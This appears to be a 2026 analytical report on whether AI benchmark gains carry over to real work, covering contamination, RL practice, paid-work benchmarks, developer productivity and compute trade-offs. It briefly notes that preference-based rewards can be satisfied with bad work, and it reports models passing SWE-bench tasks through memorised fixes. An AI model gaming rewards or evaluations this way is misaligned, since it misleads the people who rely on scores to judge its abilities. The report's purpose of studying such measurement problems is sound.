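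Reasoning can also help models identify emotions, if the distinctions are fine enough. In *Task Complexity Matters* (2026), it improved the labelling of specific emotions in 12 of 14 comparisons, but it worsened simpler judgements of sentiment in 36% to 57% of comparisons. Results are mixed on tests of whether a model can follow people's beliefs and intentions. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that reasoning models clearly won on one such test, ToMBench, but lost every comparison on another, ToMATO.

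The extra text a model writes when reasoning can make it do worse on very simple tasks. *SyntaxBench* (2026) tested models on character-level tasks such as recognising palindromes. Qwen3.6-27B did worse with reasoning on, while Gemma4-31B did about equally well with it on or off. According to *Post-Reasoning* (2026), OptimalThinkingBench includes 72 subject areas in which reasoning brings little or no benefit.

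Reasoning now helps beyond mathematics, where Sprague drew the boundary. It also helps with factual questions that take several steps and with some fine judgements, though not reliably with all of them. AISI notes that long agent runs also gain most where the model can check its own work. Mathematics and programming benefit both because developers can easily train models on them and because models can use extra tokens on them well.

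### Practice for chosen skills

Developers can train a model directly on any skill they want to improve, rather than wait for gains to transfer from other skills. They can pay experts to write tasks that use the skill, and build practice environments in which a model can attempt them. An environment usually contains the files and tools for a job, instructions, and hidden checks that score the result.

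Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, tested how much such practice helps. They work for Surge AI, which sells data of this kind. They trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,000 requests to change real software and 700 command-line jobs. On the software tasks, the model received a reward of 0.25 if it met 3 of 12 requirements, but nothing if it broke any existing function that the tests covered.

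Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when it fails. The method compares eight attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, so it learns nothing if all eight receive the same reward. With a pass-or-fail reward and a chance $q$ of passing, this happens with probability

$$q^8+(1-q)^8$$

which is 43% when $q$ is 10% and 66% when $q$ is 5%. Without partial credit, the hardest tasks would therefore waste the most practice.

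| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 60.1% | 64.8% | 4.7 |
| DeepSWE | 31.0% | 43.4% | 12.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 14.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1.4% | 12.1% | 10.7 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0.0% | 7.6% | 7.6 |
| SWE-Marathon | 5.0% | 25.0% | 20.0 |

The practice tasks resembled SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench in format, but Mehta and colleagues checked that none overlapped with the tests. Unlike the training tasks, SWE-Marathon tasks require building whole systems, which takes hours, but the 20-point gain there means only that the model completed five tasks instead of one. The trained model also became more thorough. On newly solved tasks, it tended to implement every requirement and to test against the instructions instead of its own code.

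These are real gains in software work, and they spread beyond the exact tasks practised. But all six benchmarks involve coding or command-line work, so they don't measure how far the gains extend beyond that work. An earlier experiment by the same group suggests that gains can carry over between different kinds of work. Training on office work, with no software tasks, raised another model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

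Targeted practice can also make progress look more general than it is. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on all six Guru domains together, it did about as well in each domain as a model trained only on that one. Logic, tables and program prediction had gained little from training in other domains, so their improvement came from practice in those domains themselves. After the full Guru training, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 39.4% on a type of logic puzzle, while three rival models trained on other data scored 1% or less. A table of such scores would show improvement in almost every domain even if practice in one didn't help with the others, as in Burnham's "contingent" world.

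Two tests outside the six domains help separate these possibilities. On IFEval, which tests instruction-following, the 7-billion-parameter Guru model scored 35.8%, within its rivals' range of 32.7% to 39.6%. On LiveBench, a mixed test, it scored 18.6%, while the best rival scored 19.8%. Its large advantage in the practised domains did not carry over to either test. The 32-billion-parameter version did somewhat better. It led on LiveBench by 5.5 points and was about level with the best rival on IFEval. Larger models may therefore generalise more from mixed practice, but this is only one comparison.

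### How fresh tests detect contamination

Scores can also rise because a model was trained on the test questions. Benchmark questions are often on public websites, and pretraining data includes text from much of the web. Researchers can check for this contamination by writing new questions that match the old ones in style and difficulty, then comparing the model's scores on the two sets.

Suppose a model can solve 70% of a test's questions without memorisation and has also memorised the answers to a random fifth of them. It will score $0.2+0.8\times0.7$, or 76%, on that test and 70% on a new version of equal difficulty. With 1,000 questions in each version, the 6-point gap is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. With 100 questions, it is only about one. The gap also shrinks as models improve, because fewer of the memorised questions are ones the model would otherwise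 get wrong. If the model could solve 95% of the questions without memorisation, memorising a fifth of them would add just one point.

The best-known fresh copy of a benchmark is GSM1k, which researchers at the data company Scale AI wrote in 2024 to match the school mathematics test GSM8K. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, which showed contamination, but the leading models did about as well on both tests, so contamination didn't explain their scores.

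Tests that come out in new editions offer a rougher check for leaked questions. Huan and colleagues' RL-trained model scored 55.7% on the 2024 AIME contest and 38.0% on the 2025 one. This 18-point gap is weak evidence of a leak, because nobody matched the two years for difficulty and the model also did worse on the 2025 contest before its RL training. With 30 problems a year, the gap has a standard error of up to about 13 points, so it could also be chance. A benchmark's release date can be more informative when researchers compare a model before and after training. In Mehta's experiment, the combined gain remained statistically significant on three independent sets of tasks released after the team had collected its training data, so leaked questions in that data can't explain it.

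Testing a model on a new version of a benchmark, with different questions of the same kind, detects memorised questions but not tuning to the test. If a developer trains a model on thousands of similar problems, it will do just as well on the new version because it has learned to solve that kind of problem. Researchers need a different kind of task to find out whether it learned anything more.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

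SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix 500 reported problems in public software projects. OpenAI published it in August 2024, after experts had screened out faulty tasks from an earlier version, and developers used it widely to compare coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the test and advised others to do the same. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test were responsible for the slow progress.

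Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected solutions that worked. Others checked for features that nobody had asked for. The 59.4% applies only to the tasks the engineers examined, not to the whole benchmark. But the 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, well above the 5% to 10% error rate that Epoch AI had estimated earlier. A model that failed all 82 and passed everything else would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the record.

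A model can pass a test with unstated requirements if it has memorized the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one, its written reasoning mentioned when the software project had introduced an option that the hidden tests required but the instructions left out. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task, varying its approach over 15 turns. All three could reproduce details of at least some tasks or their solutions. Gemini produced one task's description and exact fix when given only the task's identification number.

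Evaluators can prevent some kinds of cheating. Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the later fix, but it can't remove fixes that a model memorized in training. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, although it found some contamination there too. The contamination was less frequent, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

OpenAI's evidence shows that small score differences near the top of SWE-bench Verified were no longer a reliable sign of which model was better. It doesn't show how many points contamination had added, or that earlier gains were false. The gains in Mehta's experiment on newer software benchmarks show that models can still improve at this kind of work without training on the answers.

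### Tasks on which newer models do worse

If training makes some strategies more common and others rarer, a model that improves overall should still get worse at some things. That would fit AISI's finding that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture of easy and hard ones, it scored 5.9 points higher on the 2024 AIME but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming exercises.

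But chance could account for part of AISI's figure. Suppose a new model succeeds on a task 80% of the time and its predecessor 60% of the time. If each makes five attempts, the new model will have fewer successes about 14% of the time. If both succeed half the time, it will have fewer about 38% of the time. AISI hasn't yet published the detailed analysis, so it is unclear how many of the declines would reappear if the test were repeated. Each generation also brought more tasks within reach in the tests by McFadyen and colleagues, so although newer models may do worse on particular tasks, they improve on more.

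### How narrow is "narrow"?

The tasks that gain most are mainly those whose results a program can check. This large class includes much of writing and repairing software, finding security flaws, querying databases, answering questions from tables, and mathematics with a definite answer or a formal proof. Gains across most software and much of mathematics are narrow only when compared with everything people do.

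Better programming can also help with other kinds of task, because a model can turn other problems into programs. Sprague and colleagues found that models did better on mathematics and logic when they wrote a formal plan and passed it to a solver than when they worked through the problem in words. A model that gets better at programming can therefore get better at scheduling deliveries or analysing measurements, as long as it recognises that a program would help. This doesn't require the kind of transfer that Huan and Hu looked for.

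Even within the favoured fields, checks miss some of what matters. A test can show that a function returns the right number, but not that the code will be easy to change later, and a proof checker can't show that a theorem was worth proving. Outside those fields, Hu's results give little reason to expect that practice in mathematics or code will improve advice on law or medicine. Yin's results suggest that developers can train models directly on open-ended work, but the reward then depends on a model's prediction of what people would prefer, which is easier to satisfy with bad work than a good set of tests is.

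This evidence fits uneven progress better than narrow progress. The set of tasks that improve most depends on what developers can check and what they will pay people to teach, so it can change greatly without any change in how well skills transfer. A higher score in mathematics or programming is weak evidence of improvement in a skill that developers can't check well and no customer pays for.

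## Do benchmark gains carry over to real work?

Most benchmark questions are short, while a paid job can take days and involve hundreds of steps that depend on one another. A slightly better success rate on each step makes a large difference over a long job, so benchmark scores can understate progress. They can also overstate it if work mostly requires things that benchmarks leave out.

### Small gains on long tasks

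Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that flattening scores on short tasks can hide fast growth in the length of job a model can finish. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single mistake ruins the job. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$, so it succeeds at a rate $s$ on jobs of length

$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

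| Success rate per step | Steps with a 50% chance of finishing |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 |

On a benchmark of single steps, an improvement from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would add less than one percentage point to the score, yet the model could then complete jobs ten times as long.

Compounding makes scaling more useful than short tests suggest, but handling longer tasks still takes more compute. In the formula that Krajewski and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores, $-\log p$ falls as $C^{-\alpha}$, where $C$ is training compute. If single steps follow the same law, the task length $H_s$ grows as $C^{\alpha}$, and returns to compute diminish whenever $\alpha$ is below 1. If errors fell only as fast as the avoidable part of the pretraining loss, each doubling in length would take 50 to 90 times the compute.

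The formula also assumes that the error rate stays constant, that errors are independent, and that the model never corrects one. To test how models behave on long jobs, Sinha and colleagues gave them a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the accuracy of even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant error rate, it would have had to make a mistake on about one turn in 22, far more often than it did at the start.

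Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely the model was to get its next answer wrong. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect on turn 100 after an error-free record, did worse after a faulty one. The researchers suggest that pretraining may be responsible, because a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong.

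A model's horizon is shorter than the formula predicts when its errors cause more errors, and longer when it repairs them. A model that gets 99% of steps right and fixes nine-tenths of its mistakes before they do damage can complete tasks as long as those a model with 99.9% accuracy can. The improved recovery that Zhu and colleagues found after RL could therefore help as much on long tasks as a large cut in the error rate.

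In another test, models had to add as many numbers as possible in a single answer while staying at least 80% accurate. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. By the formula, that implies 99.99% and 99.81% accuracy per step, so a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points produced an 18-fold difference in length. But a simple program could do these sums without mistakes. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world jobs but not sufficient, because real jobs offer many possible actions and often more than one good plan.

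### Tests built from paid work

Two benchmarks from October 2025 gave very different impressions of how close models were to doing paid work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) based the tasks in *GDPval* on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience, in 44 occupations across the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. They found that the best models were approaching the quality of experts' work, and that scores were rising roughly linearly over time. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects, mostly from freelancers, and the best agent completed 2.5% of them acceptably.

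The projects in the Remote Labor Index (RLI) are larger and more varied. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours. They include architectural plans, product designs, animated advertisements, games and data analysis. Mazeika and colleagues say GDPval tests kinds of task that many professions share, such as writing, web research and administration. A model can do those parts of a job well and still be unable to deliver a whole project.

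Each RLI project comes with the client's brief, the input files and a professional's finished work. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. They judge the work as a whole, because early trials showed that a design could meet every item on a checklist and still fall below professional standards. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time, but almost all the AI work fails, so agreement would be high even by chance. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% of the work would agree 95% of the time.

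Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's July 2026 update, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gives results for three newer models. Hinchcliffe's *The Looming Labor Cliff* (2026) relays the figures Anthropic published with Claude Fable 5.2 in November. The last column of the table converts the scores to numbers of projects.

| Model | Results from | Score | Projects out of 240 |
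|---|---|---|---|
| Best agent at launch | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

Part of this rise comes from the test set-up. In the July tests, agents had up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it either approved the result or reached the spending limit, which was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. Still, a gain from 6 projects to 99 in about a year is probably too large for the set-up alone to explain, and developers could not easily have trained on the test projects, because most of them are private.

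The index covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork and leaves out projects that require contact with people or a long wait for results, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do 41.3% of remote work. But the score also misses some of the help AI gives, because an unfinished design counts as a failure even if a professional could complete it in an hour.

The Center for AI Safety found that AI can't yet replace the human evaluators. It built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on earlier models. On newer models, the judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 8.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface textures. A judge that never opened the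 3D file would miss this. Scores that rely on AI judges may therefore exaggerate progress on this kind of work, even when they rank the models correctly.

The July results also complicate Sinha's argument. If accumulated mistakes were the main obstacle, models should fail more often on projects that take people longer. Center for AI Safety researchers found no such pattern, and success was if anything slightly more common on longer projects. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music or test a real-time game, which a professional can do quickly. Longer projects may more often be the kinds that suit AI, and the researchers had only a few dozen successes to analyse. But across work this varied, the kind of task seems to matter more than its length.

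Epoch AI's staff tested models on their own jobs, including graphic design and planning research. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met about 65% of the requirements on average. The share of work that was ready to use could be much lower, because a model that met each of ten independent requirements 65% of the time would meet all ten only about 1% of the time. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a later round in which none of the six models tested met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, although two of them had the highest scores on its capabilities index.

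Code can pass every test and still be unwelcome in a project. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), whose company, Cognition, sells coding agents, ask whether a project's maintainer, who decides what goes into the code, would merge an AI's proposed change. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests check each change, and graders apply maintainers' criteria on whether it breaks anything else, is clean and follows the project's conventions. On the benchmark's second version, the best score in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) was 49.1%, by Claude Fable 5.2. That leaves plenty of room for improvement, even in the field where training with automatic checks has been easiest.

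### Does AI make programmers more productive?

A test of paid work shows what a model can do alone, but not whether people get more done with it. Researchers have studied the second question most closely in software. In a trial in early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers work on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they believed afterwards that it had made them 20% faster.

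METR's follow-up, with newer tools, suggested a speedup instead. Developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less, but both estimates were compatible with no effect. By then many developers were unwilling to work without AI, and some held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the trial probably missed some of the tasks on which AI helped most. METR thought the true speedup was likely larger but could no longer measure it reliably this way.

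*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains in a 28-month study of 802 developers at one software firm. In June 2025, the firm's chief technology officer told staff to double their output with AI within a year. The firm measured output in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before merging. The average developer made 21.2 a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

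The typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, which suggests that developers weren't meeting such a target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The number of pull requests that added features or fixed bugs rose more than the total. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain.

AI's share of the increase is less certain. He and colleagues compared developers who used AI with their coworkers in the same month and attributed a gain of about 1.5-fold to AI use. The rest of the increase occurred among all developers at once, and better AI may or may not have caused it. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with use. It was also much larger in newer code (44%) than in code from before 2022 (12%, which could be due to chance). That may help explain why the developers METR studied, who worked on mature projects, saw no benefit in early 2025.

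If higher benchmark scores led directly to more output, developers who used AI should have pulled further ahead of those who didn't each time a better model came out. He et al. found no clear sign of this after the releases of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6. But few developers worked without AI, only 36 after the last of these releases, so the comparison could easily have missed a real effect. It also can't detect any benefit that reached both groups, such as better automated reviews.

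The share of changes that developers later undid did not rise. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but only weak evidence against slower damage, such as code that becomes harder to maintain. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed also fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%, so fewer people may have been in a position to notice a problem.

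### From code to finished software

More pull requests don't necessarily lead to more software that people use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with similar developers from a year earlier who had not adopted AI tools. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of these tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

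| Measure | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions published for users) | 1.3 |

The effect shrinks at almost every stage towards a finished product. Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort, such as review. Their estimates imply that extra code is a poor substitute for that effort, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In a simplified version with one stage and a fixed amount of human effort, multiplying the incoming work by $k$ multiplies output by

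$$\left(w\,k^{-3}+1-w\right)^{-1/3}$$

where $w$ is the weight of the incoming work. If $w$ is one half, doubling the work raises output by 21%, and multiplying it by ten raises output by 26%. Even an unlimited supply would add no more than that. A better coding model could then keep improving on benchmarks with almost no effect on output until something changed at the human stage.

The study isn't an experiment, but the researchers matched developers on their earlier activity and found no similar effect when they applied the same method to coding tools without AI. Counting releases would understate the growth in output if each release now contains more new features, in which case output has grown by more than 30%.

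The researchers looked for this extra software in four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, sharply in two of the marketplaces. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them, and a growing share of new apps found almost no users. Either many of the additional apps were poor or people need longer to find and adopt good ones, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which could be valuable if it saves employees time.

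### New research results

The strongest evidence that models can do more than pass exams comes from their solutions to previously unsolved problems. A model can't have memorised an answer that didn't exist, and no developer could have trained it on close copies of the solution. The proof about the Navier–Stokes equations that OpenAI's system found is therefore better evidence of real mathematical ability than any benchmark score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model has helped to solve long-open problems in mathematics. Anthropic likewise reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which share an underlying model, solved two open problems in the physics of black holes.

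Anthropic's model also formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, putting a known proof into a form that a computer can check in full. Hinchcliffe, who says about 1,000 agents were involved, rightly distinguishes this from discovering new mathematics. But it was a very long job that people wanted done, and the agents had to get an enormous number of details right.

These results show that models can go beyond what people already know, but they are weaker evidence that progress is broad, because mathematics is unusually easy to check. Anthropic also says that its model designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Electronics is further from mathematics, but you can switch a device on to see whether it works, and there is no comparable test for work such as an architect's floor plan.

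Unlike benchmark scores, announcements of solved problems usually leave out the problems that the same system failed to solve. Outsiders therefore can't tell from a few successes on famous problems whether the system's success rate on hard mathematics is high or low.

METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results. Research also involves deciding which problems deserve attention and what to do when results are unclear. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain.

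### Missing abilities, slow review and slow adoption

High benchmark scores might fail to raise output because models lack abilities the work requires, people can't check AI's work fast enough, or people and companies haven't yet learned to use AI. All three seem to be happening.

A model's missing abilities show up when it works alone with plenty of time and the right tools. RLI agents had both and did not have to wait for colleagues, yet even the best one failed on 59% of projects. Epoch AI's tests support the same conclusion. Reorganisation would not have made the failed work acceptable, although better instructions or human help might have rescued some of it.

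Slow review creates a growing backlog at the human stage. In He's study, the number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer than others to go from first human review to merging, even after adjusting for size. The company coped mainly by automating reviews. In interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), other developers suggested that a rising volume of code had also led them to use AI for reviewing. In the accompanying survey, only 1% of respondents had never used AI in review, and 79% used it to understand changes or guide their own reading.

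How much review costs depends on how often the work is good enough. Suppose a professional needs $w$ hours to do a job and $r$ hours to check an AI's attempt, and does the whole job by hand if the attempt is unacceptable. If the AI succeeds with probability $q$, the expected time is

$$r+(1-q)w$$

so using AI saves time only if $q$ is greater than $r/w$. For a ten-hour job that takes two hours to check, the threshold is 20%. At Fable 5's RLI success rate of 15.8%, the professional would spend 10.4 hours, slightly more than without AI. At Fable 5.2's 41.3%, the figure would be 7.9 hours. A model can therefore improve for years without saving anyone time and then become useful quite suddenly. Better ways of checking would also help, but the failure of the Center for AI Safety's automated judge suggests that AI can't yet take over this stage where the work has no clear test.

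If slow adoption is limiting the gains, they should grow as people gain experience, even if the models stay the same. The results of He's study fit this pattern, since the benefit increased with each developer's accumulated use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output, average users gained 5% to 26%, and light users gained nothing. But productive developers may use AI more, and the models were improving over the same months, so the study can't isolate the effect of experience. Customer adoption takes even longer to measure. If use of new apps is flat because people need time to discover them, it should rise later even without better models. If it doesn't, poor quality becomes the more likely explanation.

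## When is extra computation per task worth its cost?

A higher success rate can save a professional hours of rework, but the user pays for the extra computation on every task. Whether the extra computation is worth buying depends on how much a success is worth and how much it costs to check whether an attempt succeeded.

### The cost of a checked success

Suppose an attempt costs $c$ in computation and $k$ to check, and succeeds with probability $p$. If attempts are independent and the user keeps trying until a check confirms a success, the average number of attempts is $1/p$. The average cost of a success is therefore

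$$\frac{c+k}{p}$$

Without the checking cost, this is the "cost-of-pass" that Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025, as METR describes in a review of ways to measure models.

A hypothetical model can fix software bugs at two settings. One costs $1 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, and the other costs $10 per attempt and succeeds 70% of the time.

| Cost of checking an attempt | Cost per success, cheap setting | Cost per success, costly setting |
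|---|---|---|
| $0 | $2.50 | $14.29 |
| $11 | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| $50 | $127.50 | $85.71 |

If an automatic test checks the repair for free, many cheap attempts are by far the better choice. The two settings break even when a check costs $11, or about five and a half minutes of an engineer's time at $120 an hour. If checking takes longer, it is better to buy fewer, better attempts.

When the user gets only one attempt, the costly setting adds $9 to the bill and 30 percentage points to the chance of success, or $30 per additional success. It is worth buying if a success is worth more than $30. If an unnoticed failure would also do damage, the value of a success includes the cost of the damage it avoids.

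With a continuous choice of budget, the user should keep spending until another dollar adds less than a dollar of expected value. If the score is log-linear and each tenfold increase in spending adds a share $b$ to the success rate, the best budget for a success worth $V$ is

$$x^*=\frac{b}{\ln 10}V$$

In the example, $b$ is 0.3, so the best budget is 13% of the value of a success, or $26 for a repair worth $200. A benchmark score measured with a budget of $1,000 per task is weak evidence of what a model will do for a customer with a $26 budget.

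Like pass@k, this formula is misleading when $p$ is an average over some tasks that the model always solves and others that it never solves. Erol and colleagues therefore calculate the cost separately for each problem and assign each problem to the cheapest model, or to a human expert if that costs less.

### When a person could do the next part

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) applies the same reasoning to jobs where results improve gradually. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which an agent and a person make equal progress. Agents usually do better than people on small budgets, but their progress slows sooner.

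METR tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Interviews with two leading contributors suggested that each 1% improvement took about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. METR started the agents from a version that people had already optimised heavily. The agents' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to about $3,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR retested the results.

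According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become*, the best agent, Opus 4.8, made the training about 1.5% faster, and the longest horizon was $3,300. At a human cost of $2,500 per 1% improvement, that horizon corresponds to a 1.3% improvement. If the 1.5% speedup and the $3,300 horizon come from the same run, the agent's spending beyond $3,300 added only 0.2 percentage points, which people could have achieved for about $500.

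A sensible user would stop an agent before its horizon, because an extra dollar spent on the agent starts to buy less work than a dollar of wages while the agent is still cheaper on average. Suppose an agent's gains grow with the square root of its spending and its horizon is $3,300. An extra dollar starts to buy less than a dollar of wages once spending passes $825, a quarter of the horizon. By then the agent has done work that would have cost $1,650 in wages, a saving of $825, whereas running it to the horizon would save nothing.

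In most of these runs, experiments on rented chips accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost, so running the model for free would have cut the total by less than a third. METR thinks its set-up wasted experiments, but that a more efficient one would not greatly change the horizons. The test did not cover people working with AI or the stronger models released since, so it is weak evidence about what AI can contribute to such research now.

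### Paying for training or for longer answers

A developer faces a related choice between training a larger model and running a smaller one for longer. In 2023, Villalobos and Atkinson examined several ways to make this trade in Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference*. When a model made repeated attempts at a task and checking them was costly, cutting training compute by a factor of 10 required about $10^{1.45}$, or 28, times the inference compute to match performance. MIRI later estimated a factor of $10^{1.4}$, or about 25, from models' scores on graduate-level science questions.

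At that rate, the swap seldom pays for a popular product. Let $T$ be the larger model's training bill and $I$ its inference bill over its lifetime. The smaller model saves $0.9T$ in training and adds about $24I$ in inference, so it is cheaper only if

$$24I<0.9T, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{I}{T}<0.037$$

The larger model's lifetime inference would have to use less than about 4% as much compute as its training. According to Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, OpenAI generated about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, and a typical leading model was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, each requiring three times as much compute as a token generated in use. On those figures, OpenAI would have passed the limit in about 11 days.

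The limit depends on how much extra inference compute is needed to make up for less training compute, which is uncertain. In MIRI's estimate, models trained with about $10^{25}$ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while those trained with about $10^{24}$ FLOP needed 1.6 million, which is 14 times as many, not 25. A smaller model also uses less compute per token. If model size and data grow in equal proportion, a tenth of the training compute gives a model with about a third of the parameters, so the increase in inference compute falls to about 4.5-fold.

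| Basis for the exchange rate | Increase in inference | Swap pays if inference is below this share of training |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's stated estimate | 25-fold | 3.7% |
| MIRI's token counts | 14-fold | 6.7% |
| Token counts, adjusted for model size | 4.5-fold | 25% |

Even 25% is a low limit for developers that already spend more on running their models than on training them.

Shifting a little compute from training to inference can save money even when a tenfold shift doesn't. At the 1.4 exchange rate, cutting training by 1% adds about 1.4% to inference. This saves money if inference costs less than $1/1.4$, or 71%, of training. Suppose training costs $100 million and inference costs $20 million. Halving the training compute would raise inference to about $53 million, for a total of $103 million instead of $120 million. Cutting training to a tenth would raise the total to about $510 million.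 In Epoch AI's general formula, if $\beta$ factors of ten in training can replace $\alpha$ factors of ten in inference, the cheapest plan spends a share $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$ on training. At this exchange rate, that share is 58%.

Developers with many users often make the opposite trade, training a smaller model on more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends so that each answer costs less. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) cites Llama 3 as an example and notes that the extra training lowers total cost after enough requests. Under Besiroglu's revised constants for the loss formula, a model half Chinchilla's size could reach the same loss with about 2.6 times the data. This would raise training compute by 30% and halve the compute per token. The smaller model would use less compute overall if the original model's lifetime inference compute would exceed about 60% of its training compute.

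Spending heavily on inference therefore makes most sense for rare, valuable problems. Villalobos and Atkinson found that when answers are easy to check, a million times the inference compute could replace a thousand times the training compute. That would be far too expensive for a chatbot but could be reasonable for one important proof. Extra inference works poorly as a substitute when a task requires facts the smaller model never learned, and in MIRI's data the models with more training scored higher at every token budget.

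### Are agents becoming more expensive than people?

Someone buying a finished task would naturally compare its price with a person's wages. In December 2025, Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that models' growing time horizons might come partly from spending that nobody could justify commercially. If the horizon triples each year and the cost of reaching it also triples, AI stays equally competitive with people. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the longest tasks AI can do will increasingly be ones that a person would do for less money.

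Ord asked METR for its costs, but METR deliberately gives models a larger budget than they need so that their performance levels off. He instead used a METR chart showing each model's 50% horizon at different costs. He divided the cost of reaching a horizon by its length to get a cost per hour of equivalent human work.

| Worker | Where on its cost curve | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
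| Grok 4 | Cheapest point | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | Start of its plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 45-minute horizon | $13 |
| GPT-5 | 2-hour horizon | $120 |
| o3 | Cheapest point | $40 |
| o3 | Limit, at 1.5 hours | $350 |
| Human engineer | Any task length | $120 |

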